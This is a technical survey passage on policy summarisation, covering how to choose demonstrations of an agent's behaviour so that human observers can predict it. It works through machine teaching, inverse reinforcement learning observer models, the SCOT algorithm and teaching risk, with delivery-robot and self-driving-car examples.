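# Choosing which agent behaviour to show people by modelling how they infer from it

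## What it means to choose demonstrations for an observer

Policy summarisation means conveying how an artificial agent generally behaves by showing a person a few well-chosen examples of its behaviour. The agent might be a delivery robot, a self-driving car or a program that recommends drug doses. Someone who has to supervise it, or decide whether to use it, wants to know what it will do in situations they have not seen, but there are too many of those to watch. Replaying old runs is a poor substitute because, as Amir and Amir point out in *HIGHLIGHTS* (2018), a self-driving car may spend an hour stuck in traffic. One way to choose the examples is to build an observer model and show the examples from which it learns most. The observer is the person who watches the examples and then tries to predict what the agent will do elsewhere, and the model is a computational account of how that person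 generalises from what they see.

The standard illustration comes from *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (Huang, Held and colleagues, 2017). A self-driving car in the middle lane of a highway has to move into the right lane. If the right lane is empty, the car simply moves over, as any car would, reckless or timid, so the observer learns nothing about how it trades safety against speed. If another car is there, the self-driving car must either speed up and cut in ahead or brake and fall in behind, and the observer learns something from either choice that applies on other roads. A passenger who knows that the car is defensive will expect it to brake suddenly before a merge, which may frighten a passenger who doesn't know this. Informative situations are also fairly rare. The study's simulator could produce 21,216 highway configurations, each with three lanes and one other car,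 and in most of them the self-driving car never had to deal with the other car.

### The agent and its rewards

Nearly all work on this problem describes the agent with a Markov decision process, the usual mathematical model of something that acts step by step. At each step the world is in some state s, which for the car is the positions and speeds of both vehicles. The agent takes an action a, such as steering or accelerating, and the rules of the world determine the next state, perhaps with some chance involved. The policy π is the rule that gives the agent's action in every state. Following a policy from some starting state produces a trajectory, a sequence of states and the actions taken in them.

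Each step also brings a reward, a number that may be negative, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as it can over the whole run. Later rewards usually count for less, because a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 multiplies a reward t steps away by γ to the power t. With γ at 0.95, a reward 14 steps ahead counts about half as much as an immediate one. An optimal policy, written π*, maximises expected discounted reward.

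Most observer models assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features,

R = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … = w·φ

where the φ's measure things about the situation and the reward weights w say how much the agent gains or loses from each. The car's features were its closeness to the other vehicle, acceleration, departure from its initial speed, turning, and distance from its goal. An "aggressive" car and a "defensive" one share these features and differ only in the weights.

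*Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (Lee, Simmons and Admoni, 2024) uses a simpler example, a delivery robot that carries a package across a grid. The robot's reward is −1 for each step, −3 for crossing a patch of mud and +3.5 for recharging its battery. It therefore goes around mud when the detour adds two steps, because it loses 2 instead of 3, and drives straight through when the detour would add four.

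The observer does not know these weights, but is usually modelled as knowing a good deal else. Lee and colleagues assume that people know everything about the robot's world except the weights, and they told their participants in advance which features mattered. That assumption is reasonable in an experiment, but less obviously true of a passenger in a real car, who may never have considered that the car's initial speed is one of those features.

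### What goes into a summary

A demonstration is a piece of the agent's actual behaviour shown to the observer, and a policy summary is a small set of demonstrations meant to convey the whole policy. Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne (2019), in *Summarizing agent strategies*, define a summary as a set of k state-action pairs, where the budget k reflects the observer's limited time and patience.

Demonstrations vary in length. The shortest is a single state with the agent's action in it, such as one patient's blood results and the treatment the agent recommends. A single state does not work well for a car, because a one-second clip shows almost nothing, so Amir and Amir select trajectories instead. Their algorithm finds a state worth showing and cuts out a stretch around it, including what led up to it. In their experiments, each summary contained five stretches of 40 states.

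A third option is to select whole environments. In the merging study the algorithm never picked a moment from a recording. It picked the lanes, the other car's position and speed, and the goal, and then the self-driving car did whatever was optimal for it there. This gives the selector a lot of freedom, since it can build a situation that the agent might take weeks to run into, and it keeps the demonstration honest, since the behaviour is still the agent's own. (Honesty is not universal in this literature. Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, deliberately showed some learners wrong trajectories and asked them to explain and correct the mistake.)

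### Two ways to select

Importance heuristics depend only on the agent and use no model of the observer. They rely mainly on the action value Q(s, a), the discounted reward the agent expects if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. Amir and Amir define a state's importance as the gap between the values of its best and worst actions, max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a). *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (Huang, Bhatia and colleagues, 2018) calls a state critical when the best action's value exceeds the average action's by more than some threshold, or when the policy has low entropy there, meaning it puts nearly all its probability on a few actions. These rules take little computation, and experiments with people, covered in a later section, give them some support.

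But an important state may tell an observer little. When the vehicle in front brakes hard, the choice of action matters a great deal, so the state is critical by any of these definitions. Every sensible driving policy would brake there, however, so an observer who expected braking learns very little about how this car differs from others. They do learn that the car isn't broken, which may be what they wanted to know. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Policy Summarization* (2025) makes the same criticism more generally, that rules for picking key states don't account for what the person already believes.

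The other route is machine teaching, in which the teacher already has a model and looks for the examples that will produce it in a learner. Ordinary machine learning does the reverse, starting from examples and looking for a model that fits them. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a geologist who can tell igneous from sedimentary rock at sight but cannot transfer that ability directly to a student, so she can only choose which rocks to show.

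Their simplest case shows how many examples a good choice can save. A learner has to find a threshold between 0 and 1, where items below it are negative and items above it are positive. With randomly drawn examples, it needs on the order of a thousand to get within 0.001. A learner that chooses its own questions can halve the remaining interval each time and needs around ten. A teacher who knows the threshold needs only two examples, a negative item just below it and a positive item just above.

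Teaching with fewer examples depends on knowing how the learner learns, as Zhu and colleagues also illustrate. Suppose the target is a line through the origin, y = θ*x, and the teacher shows a single point on it, (x, θ*x). A learner that fits by ordinary least squares recovers θ* at once. A learner that uses ridge regression, which penalises steep slopes with strength λ, estimates the slope as θ*x²/(x² + λ), which is too shallow. This teacher could compensate by moving the point off the line, but a teacher who may show only what the agent really does has to find other true examples.

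For policies, Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, write the problem as

maximise ρ( π̂(T, M), π* ) over sets T ⊆ D, subject to |T| = k

D is the set of all state-action pairs that agree with the agent's policy π*, so every candidate demonstration shows something the agent would actually do. T is the summary, k is its size, and M is the observer model. π̂(T, M) is the policy that the modelled observer would attribute to the agent after seeing only T, and ρ measures how similar that policy is to π*.

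ρ can be defined in more than one way. For one of their two observer models, Lage and colleagues choose the examples that leave the fewest wrong predictions in the states not shown. For the other, they use an all-or-nothing criterion, which is met if the agent's real policy would be optimal under the reward weights that M infers. The merging study instead uses the probability that the observer model assigns to the agent's true weights. This target is only slightly different, since an observer who has the right weights can work out the policy, but different weights can also produce the same policy. Doubling every weight, for instance, changes none of the agent's decisions.

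Finding the best set of examples exactly usually takes too much computation. One of the test worlds in Lage and colleagues is a nine-by-nine grid with summaries of 24 states, and there are more than 10²⁰ ways to choose 24 squares out of 81. The algorithms therefore tend to add one example at a time, choosing whichever helps most at that point.

### Two guesses about the observer

Everything in the objective except M comes from the agent or from the designer's preferences. M is a hypothesis about people, and two such hypotheses are the most widely used.

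An observer modelled with inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers reward weights that would make the demonstrated behaviour sensible, then predicts what the agent will do in other situations by planning with those weights, much as the agent itself would. The observer need not be able to write the weights down, and in the merging study Huang and colleagues ask only for an implicit grasp of the trade-offs. The next section gives the algorithms for an observer who makes this inference perfectly.

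Under imitation learning (IL), the observer predicts the agent's action in a new state by finding a similar demonstrated state and assuming the same action, without considering a goal. For example, *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator* (2025) uses IL for one of its summary scores. It trains a classifier on the summary to copy the agent's actions, then checks how probable the classifier makes the agent's real actions in other states. The paper justifies this score with a conjecture that people read summaries in roughly this way.

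When people explain how they predict an agent's behaviour, some describe comparing similar cases and others describe inferring a goal. In a study by Lage and colleagues, one participant described choosing treatments "based on the similarity of the blood tests levels". Another, who had watched an agent on a coloured grid, decided that it was "always working towards a blue square".

The delivery robot example shows how IRL and IL observers can predict different behaviour from the same demonstrations. Suppose an observer has seen the robot make a two-step detour around a patch of mud, and drive through the mud when the detour would take four steps. On a third map, the squares near the robot look just as they did in the first demonstration, but a wall further along makes the way round six steps longer. An IRL observer concludes that avoiding mud is worth between two and four extra steps to the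 robot, and correctly predicts that it will drive through. An IL observer who compares the robot's immediate surroundings finds that the first demonstration matches best, and predicts a detour.

IRL is not always the better way to reason about an agent, because the observer needs to know what each action leads to and has to plan with that knowledge. This is easy on a small grid. It is harder in another of the test worlds in Lage and colleagues, a simulator of HIV treatment, where the state consists of six biomarkers and the agent decides whether to give each of two drugs. An observer who does not know how the drugs change the biomarkers over time can hardly infer the agent's goal from its prescriptions, but can still find a patient with similar blood results by comparing the numbers.

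The IL prediction also depends on how similarity is measured. An imitator who compared maps by the length of the way round would have matched the third map to the second demonstration and got the answer right. So we can test IL only with a particular measure of similarity, and something like this is true of IRL and its list of features.

### Measuring whether it worked

The natural test is to ask the observer what the agent will do in situations the examples did not include. Studies score the answers in several ways, which matters when comparing their results.

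Prediction accuracy is the share of unseen states for which the observer names the agent's actual action. It is easy to understand and has an obvious baseline, since an observer who guesses among four treatments will be right a quarter of the time. But when two actions are equally good, it counts an observer who names the other one as wrong, even though they have misunderstood nothing. Lage and colleagues left such states out of their grid-world test.

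Participants in the merging study saw four trajectories for each test situation, picked the one that best matched the car's style, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. Asking them for an action would not have worked because steering is continuous, nor would asking them to drive like the car, because people drive in their own style. The confidence score is the rating if the choice is correct and minus the rating if it is not, so a wrong choice scores lower the more confident the participant was.

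Regret is the reward lost by the observer's predicted behaviour compared with the agent's optimal behaviour. Suppose the delivery robot has mud ahead and can take a two-step detour, which loses 2 in reward. If an observer predicts that it will cross one patch of mud, which loses 3, the regret is 1. If an observer predicts that it will cross three patches, the regret is 7. A binary right-or-wrong score treats these predictions alike, though the first observer has the penalty for mud nearly right and the second seems to think there is none. Narayan reports regret separately because the binary score may be too coarse.

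Value difference applies the same idea to a whole reconstructed policy. It is the absolute difference between the total reward the agent's policy collects and the total the reconstructed policy collects. It can disagree sharply with accuracy. A reconstruction may be wrong in many states where the action hardly matters and lose almost no reward, or be wrong in one state and run into a ghost in Pac-Man. Because value difference requires a prediction for every state that comes up, it suits simulated observers better than people, who will answer perhaps a dozen questions before they lose interest.

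None of these measures records whether the observer liked the summary or felt that it helped. Many studies do ask, and *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that such ratings are useful for learning what people prefer but insufficient on their own. While piloting her study, Narayan noticed that participants often rated a test as more informative when it confirmed what they already believed. This is a reason to distrust ratings of demonstrations, since a good demonstration frequently contradicts what the observer believes. An observer who expects a detour and sees the robot drive through the mud has learned something, but may well feel more confused than before.

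In an experiment by Lee and colleagues with 206 participants, one teaching method left people with 43% less regret than another, but their ratings of how well they understood the agent did not detectably differ between methods. The ratings did differ between tasks. People reported understanding the easier of the two tasks better (3.90 against 3.34 on a five-point scale), and they also predicted it better. The design may partly explain why ratings differed between tasks but not methods, because each participant did both tasks but saw only one teaching method, and so had no other to compare it with.

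## The mathematics of teaching an observer who infers rewards exactly

The easiest IRL observer to analyse never makes a mistake, knows how the agent's world works, and knows which features the reward depends on. They treat every action they see as proof that no other action would have earned the agent more, and rule out only the reward weights that conflict with that proof. Nobody reasons quite like this (the next section covers observers who infer approximately), but the assumption lets a designer calculate exactly what each demonstration teaches, and therefore which ones to show.

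### From an action to an inequality

The calculation starts from the feature counts μ(s, a), the expected discounted total of each feature if the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. For the delivery robot, the feature counts cover mud patches crossed, recharges and steps. Since the reward is a sum of features weighted by w, the action value is the same weighted sum of feature counts, Q(s, a) = w·μ(s, a).

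An optimal agent takes action a only if no other action has a higher value, so Q(s, a) ≥ Q(s, b) for every other action b. In terms of feature counts, this becomes

w·(μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)) ≥ 0

Each possible w is a point in a space with one dimension per feature. The inequality holds only on one side of a flat boundary through the origin, so the observer can discard the other half of the space. Every other action the agent could have taken adds a boundary, and so does every further state in the demonstration. The weights that satisfy all the inequalities form the behavioural equivalence class of the demonstration.

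The class of a whole policy contains the weights under which the agent's action is optimal in every state. *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2019) uses Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's 2000 theorem that this class is exactly the intersection of the half-spaces from all states and actions. A summary covers only some of the states, so it gives fewer half-spaces and its class is usually larger. Exact teaching aims to make the two classes equal with as few demonstrations as possible.

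Because every boundary passes through the origin, no demonstration can determine the overall scale of the weights. *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2022) therefore fixes the length of w at 1, which also excludes the all-zero weights that would make any behaviour optimal. The possible weights then lie on the surface of a sphere. Each boundary cuts the sphere in half, but it may remove much more or much less than half of the weights that earlier boundaries left possible.

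These inequalities compare the chosen action with the rejected ones but do not rank the rejected ones against each other. In an example from *Reward Compatibility* (2025), an expert with three options eats a muffin, and the observer learns nothing about which of the other two the expert would prefer.

### What two trips past the mud establish

Suppose the delivery robot stands two squares below its destination, with a patch of mud on the square between. As before, the robot loses 1 for each step and 3 for each patch of mud. With no discounting, its total reward is the sum of these losses. Going straight takes two steps and crosses one patch, for a total of −5. Going round takes four steps, for a total of −4, so the robot goes round.

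The feature counts, as (mud, steps), are (0, 4) for going round and (1, 2) for going straight, and the difference is (−1, 2). The observer therefore learns that

−w_mud + 2w_step ≥ 0, or w_mud ≤ 2w_step

The robot also took no pointless steps. Stepping backwards first would have added two steps to the same delivery, so −2w_step ≥ 0 and steps cannot be rewarding. Together these inequalities show that crossing mud reduces the robot's reward by at least as much as two steps do.

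Now widen the mud to three squares, with the robot facing the middle one. Going straight still totals −5, but going round takes six steps and totals −6, so the robot crosses. The difference in feature counts is (1, 2) − (0, 6) = (1, −4), which gives

w_mud − 4w_step ≥ 0, or w_mud ≥ 4w_step

Since both weights are negative, this means the penalty for mud is at most four times the penalty for a step. The observer has inferred that the ratio is between two and four, and the true ratio is three.

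How much a demonstration narrows the possible rewards depends on what the observer has already seen. The robot's reward has three features, including recharges, so the weights lie on a sphere. The detour alone leaves about 7% of the sphere's surface, and adding the crossing reduces this to about 3.5%. The crossing alone, combined with the four-step limit and the fact that steps are not rewarding, would leave about 46%, because mud might carry no penalty for a robot that drives through it.

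The observer can now predict some journeys they have never seen. For example, they can predict that the robot will not take the six-step detour from the previous section. If the robot faces two patches in a row and the detour takes two extra steps, it will go round, because crossing both patches is at least as bad as taking four extra steps.

The observer cannot tell which route the robot will prefer when the detour takes between two and four extra steps per patch. Extra steps on a grid always come in pairs, so a detour of three steps per patch can occur as six steps round two patches, but not as three steps round one. A wrong guess does no harm in that case, because the robot loses 6 on either route. With three patches in a row, a wrong guess matters. The robot would accept an eight-step detour, losing 8 instead of 9, and refuse a ten-step one. The observer cannot predict either choice,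 because they know only that crossing three patches is as bad as taking between 6 and 12 extra steps.

Whether two demonstrations are enough depends on which maps the observer will face. If every map has a single patch on the way, the detour and the crossing determine every choice, and the two classes are equal. Adding maps with three patches shrinks the policy's class, because the robot's behaviour there is optimal only if the penalty for mud is between 2⅔ and 3⅓ steps. The same two demonstrations are then no longer enough.

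Discounting changes the boundaries slightly. Brown and Niekum use a grid of six cells, with a terminal cell in one corner, a grey cell beside it, and white cells elsewhere. The agent starts on the far side of the grey cell and goes around it through white cells. Without discounting, this would show that the penalty for a grey cell is at least three times that for a white one. With γ at 0.9, the factor is 1 + γ² + γ³, or about 2.54, because the extra white cells come later and count for less. They also give a less informative demonstration of the same policy, in which avoiding the grey cell takes no extra steps. It shows only that grey is no better than white, so the two could be equally bad.

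A designer could also teach the observer about the weights by saying which of two routes the agent would prefer, including routes it would never take. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that the full set of such comparisons leaves strictly less ambiguity about the reward than the full set of optimal demonstrations. Telling the observer that the delivery robot would rather cross three patches of mud than take ten extra steps would lower the upper limit on the penalty per patch from 4 steps to 3⅓.

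### Choosing demonstrations by the volume they remove

One way to choose demonstrations is to pick whichever removes most of the remaining weights. *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks* (Cakmak and Lopes, 2012) was the first paper to do this for an IRL learner. Its algorithm draws many random weight vectors and estimates the volume of weights still possible from the fraction that satisfy all the inequalities so far. It then looks for the starting state and trajectory that would reduce this fraction most, adds that trajectory to the summary, and repeats.

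Picking demonstrations one at a time is not always optimal, but Cakmak and Lopes show that there is a limit to how far it falls short. A demonstration never removes more weights late in the sequence than it would have removed earlier, since other demonstrations may already have ruled some of them out. This property is called submodularity, and a classic theorem about it guarantees that the greedy choice removes at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the volume that the best set of the same size would remove.

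They tested the algorithm on four navigation tasks with a simulated IRL learner, comparing its choices with demonstrations from random starting points. To perform as well, the learner needed about 16 times as many random demonstrations in two of the tasks and about eight times as many in the other two. The algorithm tended to start the agent where the best route was only slightly better than an alternative. In a task where dark terrain carried a larger penalty than light terrain, a single demonstration was enough. It began where a long route over light terrain was only just better than a short one over dark terrain.

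People seldom find such starting points on their own. Cakmak and Lopes asked 80 people to choose demonstrations for a learner, with ten people in each combination of task and instructions. Five of the 40 who received no advice chose an optimal set. The other 40 read that a path is more informative when the alternatives near its start are also good options, and 17 chose an optimal set. The advice reduced the average remaining uncertainty in all four tasks, but the reduction was statistically significant in only one.

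However, volume is a poor guide to when to stop. Suppose the delivery robot is indifferent between crossing two patches of mud and taking a six-step detour, and the summary shows it doing each once. Together, the two inequalities make a patch of mud exactly as bad as three steps. The weights that satisfy this form a flat sheet, which has no volume, so the algorithm measures the remaining uncertainty as zero. But the observer may still have no idea what the robot will do to recharge its battery. Brown and Niekum found this flaw. They also point out that random sampling estimates volumes badly when there are many features, because the region of possible weights soon becomes so thin that few or none of the random vectors land in it.

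### Set Cover Optimal Teaching

Brown and Niekum avoid measuring volume by listing the inequalities that define the policy's class and looking for demonstrations that together supply all of them. This is a set cover problem, where the goal is to find the fewest sets in a collection that together contain every item. They call their algorithm Set Cover Optimal Teaching (SCOT).

SCOT begins by solving the planning problem once to find the agent's optimal policy. It then computes the feature counts μ(s, a) for every state and action using a recursion, in which the count for a state is its own features plus the discounted count of wherever the agent goes next. From these counts it writes down the inequality for every state and every rejected action.

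Most of these inequalities are redundant, so SCOT removes them. It scales each one to a standard length and deletes duplicates. For each remaining inequality, it uses linear programming to search for weights that violate it but satisfy all the others, and drops the inequality if there are none. For the delivery robot on the two maps above, the full list includes w_step ≤ 0 and w_mud ≤ 0, meaning that neither steps nor mud are rewarding. Both follow from the limits 4w_step ≤ w_mud ≤ 2w_step, which can hold only if neither weight is positive. Only these two limits on w_mud remain.

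SCOT then generates candidate demonstrations by running the policy from every possible starting state, and finds which of the remaining inequalities each one supplies. It picks the candidate that supplies the most, removes those inequalities from the list, and repeats until none are left. If the only candidates are the detour and the crossing, SCOT needs both. If there is also a map with both obstacles on one route, separated by a doorway that brings the robot back to the middle, SCOT picks that map first and needs no others.

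The algorithm always terminates with the summary's class equal to the policy's class. Brown and Niekum conclude that an observer who adopts any weights in the class, apart from ones that make the reward the same everywhere, can plan with them without losing any reward. This holds in the interior of the class but can fail on its boundary. In their six-cell grid, the class includes weights that give white cells zero reward and grey cells negative reward. An observer with those weights would agree that the agent's route is optimal, but would think it equally good to wander among the white cells forever. An inference algorithm is unlikely to return exactly such weights, so this matters little in simulation.

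The paper also describes SCOT as a (1 − 1/e)-approximation to the smallest set of demonstrations that defines the class. I think this misstates the standard result, which applies to a fixed number of demonstrations. The first k demonstrations that SCOT picks supply at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, as many inequalities as the best k could. The usual greedy set cover guarantee for the number of demonstrations needed to supply all n inequalities is weaker. The greedy set may be up to 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n times as large as the smallest one, or about 3.6 times for n = 20.

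The fixed-budget version is probably more useful to a designer, since people will watch only a few demonstrations. But it counts an inequality that matters only when three patches of mud lie in a row as much as one that affects every trip. Conveying 63% of the inequalities therefore won't necessarily let people predict 63% of the agent's behaviour.

### How it compares with the volume method

Brown and Niekum compared the two algorithms on 20 random nine-by-nine grids with eight features, where each demonstration was a single state and action. They gave each summary to a simulated IRL learner and measured how often the resulting policy took a suboptimal action and how much reward it lost. The volume method stopped when no further demonstration reduced its estimate.

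| Method | Pairs shown | Wrong actions | Reward lost | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume method, 10⁵ samples | 5.15 | 31.4% | 1.539 | 568 |
| Volume method, 10⁶ samples | 6.65 | 19.6% | 1.076 | 1,621 |
| Volume method, 10⁷ samples | 8.45 | 18.6% | 0.555 | 10,291 |
| SCOT | 17.16 | 0.7% | 0.001 | 0.97 |
| SCOT, redundant inequalities kept | 66.74 | 0.6% | 0.001 | 12.4 |
| Random pairs | 17.70 | 10.1% | 0.015 | 0 |

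SCOT took about a second, while the slowest version of the volume method took nearly three hours and still left the learner wrong in almost a fifth of the states. But the difference in accuracy has more to do with when the methods stopped than with which demonstrations they chose. The volume method stopped after half as many demonstrations as SCOT, and the results do not show whether its first eight were worse than SCOT's first eight. Random pairs also beat the volume method, simply because there were more of them.

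With about the same number of examples, SCOT left the learner with 0.7% wrong actions, compared with 10.1% for random pairs. But the random pairs had already brought the lost reward close to zero, so SCOT could improve it only slightly. In most of the states the learner got wrong after random teaching, the choice hardly mattered.

Seventeen pairs is also a lot to show a person. That is about a fifth of the grid's 81 squares, even though the world has only eight features and the observer forgets nothing. Longer trajectories would help because each one supplies several inequalities, but a person would then have to notice which moments were informative.

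### What the guarantee assumes

SCOT's guarantee requires the agent to behave optimally. If a trained robot takes two unnecessary steps even once, the exact observer must conclude that 2w_step ≥ 0. Combined with the earlier demonstrations, this forces the weights for both steps and mud to zero, which would make all routes equally good. An observer who allowed for mistakes would treat the extra steps as an error.

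The observer must also rule out all weights that violate the inequalities. Brown and Niekum call this the halfspace assumption. They prove that three common IRL algorithms satisfy it when the demonstrations are treated as error-free. Bayesian IRL, for example, normally gives every action some probability, with better actions more likely. As its confidence parameter grows without limit, the probability of a suboptimal action falls to zero, so only weights that make the demonstrated actions optimal remain.

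The observer must also be able to plan. They need to know what every action leads to, both to work out the inequalities and to predict behaviour from the weights afterwards. The inequalities compare the agent's policy with taking one different action and then returning to that policy. Lee and colleagues argue that people are unlikely to consider all of these one-action deviations, and that many of the resulting routes would look senseless to them.

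A wider patch of mud shows how this can go wrong. Suppose it is five squares across, so that going round takes six extra steps, and the robot drives straight through the middle. A person would probably conclude that mud costs at most six steps. But if the robot had stepped sideways first and then followed its own policy, it would have crossed the mud anyway from there. The two routes have the same amount of mud, so mud drops out of the comparison, and the inequality shows only that steps are costly. SCOT would give this demonstration no credit for limiting the price of mud. (Lee and colleagues instead compare the robot's route with the one the observer would have expected, an approach covered with its experiments in a later section.)

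The exact observer does not consider that somebody chose the examples. Suppose a summary contains only the two-step detour. The exact observer concludes that crossing mud is at least as bad as taking two extra steps, but not how much worse it might be. An observer who believes that a competent teacher chose the summary might reason that the teacher would have included a detour the robot refuses, if there were one. This observer would wrongly expect the robot to go round any patch of mud, however long the detour. Such reasoning helps when the teacher has chosen well. Brown and Niekum built a version of Bayesian IRL that favours rewards under which the demonstrations look informative as well as optimal, and in a simulated ball-sorting task it learned from fewer demonstrations than the standard version.

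### When the observer sees different features

Knowing the wrong features is a worse problem for an observer than inferring roughly, because more demonstrations may not help. Consider someone who knows about mud and steps but doesn't know that the robot's battery recharges on certain squares. They see the robot take two extra steps to pass over one of these squares when there is no mud nearby. As far as they can tell, the extra steps achieve nothing. The demonstration is optimal, but the exact observer ends up with zero weights, just as after the dithering.

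Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, analyse this problem. In their model, the true reward is w*·φ(s), where w* has length 1, but the learner sees only Aφ(s). The matrix A represents the learner's view of the world. In the simplest case it just leaves some features out. Two policies whose feature counts differ only in ways that A hides look the same to the learner. Haug and colleagues define the teaching risk as

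ρ = max w*·v over all v with Av = 0 and length at most 1

This is the part of the reward that lies in directions the learner cannot see. It is 0 when the learner sees everything that matters and 1 when they see none of it.

For the delivery robot, the weights for mud, recharging and steps are −3, 3.5 and −1, or about −0.64, 0.74 and −0.21 when scaled to length 1. If the observer is unaware of one feature, the teaching risk is the absolute value of that feature's scaled weight, which is 0.74 for recharging, 0.64 for mud and 0.21 for steps.

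The risk limits how much harm the mismatch can do. If the learner's policy matches the agent's feature counts perfectly as far as the learner can see, the difference in true reward between the two policies is at most

ρ × ‖μ(agent) − μ(learner)‖

Haug and colleagues prove a similar bound for a learner who matches only approximately. Their learner is trained to do the task rather than to predict what someone else will do, but the same mathematics applies if we treat the learner's policy as the observer's prediction, which makes the lost reward regret.

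A row of five cells with rewards −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 illustrates the danger. The learner can tell only whether the agent is in the middle cell. The optimal policy goes to the right-hand end and moves back and forth between the last two cells. Its mirror image, which does the same at the left-hand end, passes through the middle cell exactly as often, so the learner cannot tell the two apart and may adopt the mirror image, the worst policy available. The teaching risk is 1 because the middle cell's reward is 0. The teacher would do better in the worst case by showing a policy that moves back and forth between the middle cell and the one to its right, because the mirror image of that policy is only mildly bad.

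They also prove that, whenever the teaching risk is above zero, the policy that is optimal under the true reward looks suboptimal under every reward the learner could construct from the features they see. The proof assumes that the set of achievable feature counts has a smooth boundary. In a finite grid that set has corners, so an observer with mismatched features may still find reward weights that fit the policy. For example, someone who has never heard of recharging can fully explain the robot's behaviour on maps with no recharging squares, but will have trouble on maps that have them.

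In simulations on grids with 100 features, learners with a lower teaching risk performed more consistently. The bound was pessimistic, since many learners with a high risk still did well, especially with little discounting, when a learner needs to know about only some of the rewarding places.

Haug and colleagues propose teaching the features as well as the behaviour. Their algorithm repeatedly teaches the learner whichever available feature would reduce the teaching risk most, then gives demonstrations. It beat teaching features at random. A variant that simulated the learner's progress after each possible feature did slightly better, but it took much longer and required knowledge of the learner's algorithm. For the delivery robot, this approach means telling the observer about recharging before showing them anything. This takes little effort when the designer knows what the observer is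 missing, but a learned driving policy may depend on features that nobody has a name for.

### When the observer has preferences of their own

The observer may also understand the demonstrations but have preferences or limits that keep them from following the agent's example. In *Learner-aware Teaching*, Tschiatschek, Ghosh and colleagues (2019) study a learner who copies the teacher's feature counts as closely as their own constraints allow. In one example, the learner collects stars worth 1 each and pluses worth 0.9 on a grid. Objects reappear as soon as the learner collects them, so the best policy is to go to the nearest star and stay there. But the stars are near green squares, which this learner wants to avoid.

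A teacher who ignores the learner's constraint demonstrates the optimal policy. The learner copies it as closely as possible without going near green, and so collects little of anything. A teacher who knows about the constraint instead shows the learner how to collect pluses, which the learner can do and which is nearly as good. Tschiatschek and colleagues measure the benefit as the highest reward the learner could achieve within their constraints, minus the reward of the permitted policy closest to the optimal one. This difference is never negative, because the learner could always choose that closest policy.

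They simulated five kinds of learner, from one with no preferences to one with six things to avoid, and averaged the results over ten random grids. The learner with no preferences earned about 8 with either teacher. The other four earned at most 0.01 with the teacher who ignored their preferences, but between 1.30 and 7.20 with the teacher who took them into account, with less for those who had more to avoid. A teacher who didn't know the constraints in advance could approach the performance of one who did by watching how the learner responded and adjusting over several rounds.

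How much this matters for policy summaries depends on what the observer wants to do. Someone who only wants to predict an agent doesn't have to share its aims. In one of the paper's examples, a vegetarian may not want to learn to roast a chicken but can still predict that a robot cook will roast one. Predictions suffer when observers assume the agent shares their preferences, as when someone who would never drive through mud expects the robot to avoid it at any cost. The theory does not cover this error, because its learner matches feature counts and does not try to infer what someone else wants.

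The remedy is a problem for summaries because the teacher demonstrates something it would not do itself. This is true both of the teacher who shows pluses and of the teacher in the row of five cells who stays near the middle. Such demonstrations are reasonable if the goal is for the learner to do well, but they mislead an observer who is trying to learn what the agent will do. The formulation in the previous section rules them out by requiring every demonstration to agree with the agent's policy. A designer who follows that rule can still choose among true demonstrations or explain a missing feature.

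Differences between observers create a further difficulty, because a designer often has to make one summary for many people. In *Class Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learners*, Lopes and Melo (2019) identify conditions under which the same demonstration can teach a group of differing IRL learners, and find that this may become impossible as the differences grow. For example, an observer who knows that the delivery robot recharges needs to see it go out of its way to do so to learn how much it values recharging, but the same demonstration leaves an observer who doesn't know about recharging with no sensible weights.

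## Models of observers who infer roughly or imitate

An exact observer would need only one demonstration from the self-driving car to infer its reward weights. Steering and speed vary continuously, so nearly any change to the weights changes the car's best trajectory a little. Huang and colleagues found an environment where the best trajectory under the true weights differed at least slightly from the best trajectory under every other candidate, so a single example ruled out all the others. No passenger could make this inference, because people see a car's position and speed only approximately and can't tell a perfect merge from one that is very slightly worse.

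Huang and colleagues model an observer who infers reward weights roughly. Lage and colleagues model an observer who predicts the agent's action from similar cases, without considering rewards.

### Eliminating weights or doubting them

The rough observer starts with a prior P(w), which gives the probability they assign to each candidate w before seeing anything. After seeing trajectories ξ₁ to ξₙ, their belief is

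P(w | ξ₁, …, ξₙ) ∝ P(w) × P(ξ₁ | w) × … × P(ξₙ | w)

where P(ξ | w) is how probable they would find the trajectory ξ if the agent's weights were w. Because the belief is a product, the order of the demonstrations makes no difference, and the observer never forgets one.

To get P(ξ | w), the observer compares the trajectory they saw with ξ_w, the best trajectory under the candidate weights. Let d be the distance between the two. Huang and colleagues consider two ways of using it, which they call deterministic and probabilistic:

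elimination: P(ξ | w) ∝ 1 if d ≤ τ, and 0 otherwise

downweighting: P(ξ | w) ∝ e^(−λd)

An observer who eliminates drops any candidate whose best trajectory is further than τ from the one shown, and treats the rest alike. An observer who downweights keeps every candidate, but believes in it less the further its best trajectory is from the one shown.

The distance itself can take three forms. Reward distance is what the agent would have lost by taking the demonstrated trajectory if w had been its true weights:

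d = w·φ(ξ_w) − w·φ(ξ)

Here φ(ξ) is the discounted total of each feature along the trajectory. The model describes an observer who has trouble comparing two totals. With elimination and τ = 0, it reduces to the exact observer.

Physical distance ignores reward and measures how far apart the two trajectories are, averaged over T time steps:

d = (1/T) Σ ‖s_t(w) − s_t‖

This observer can't distinguish trajectories that look alike. A car's state includes position, speed and steering angle, so a designer may have to rescale these before adding them up. The formula also compares trajectories moment by moment, so it treats two cars that follow the same path a few seconds apart as very different.

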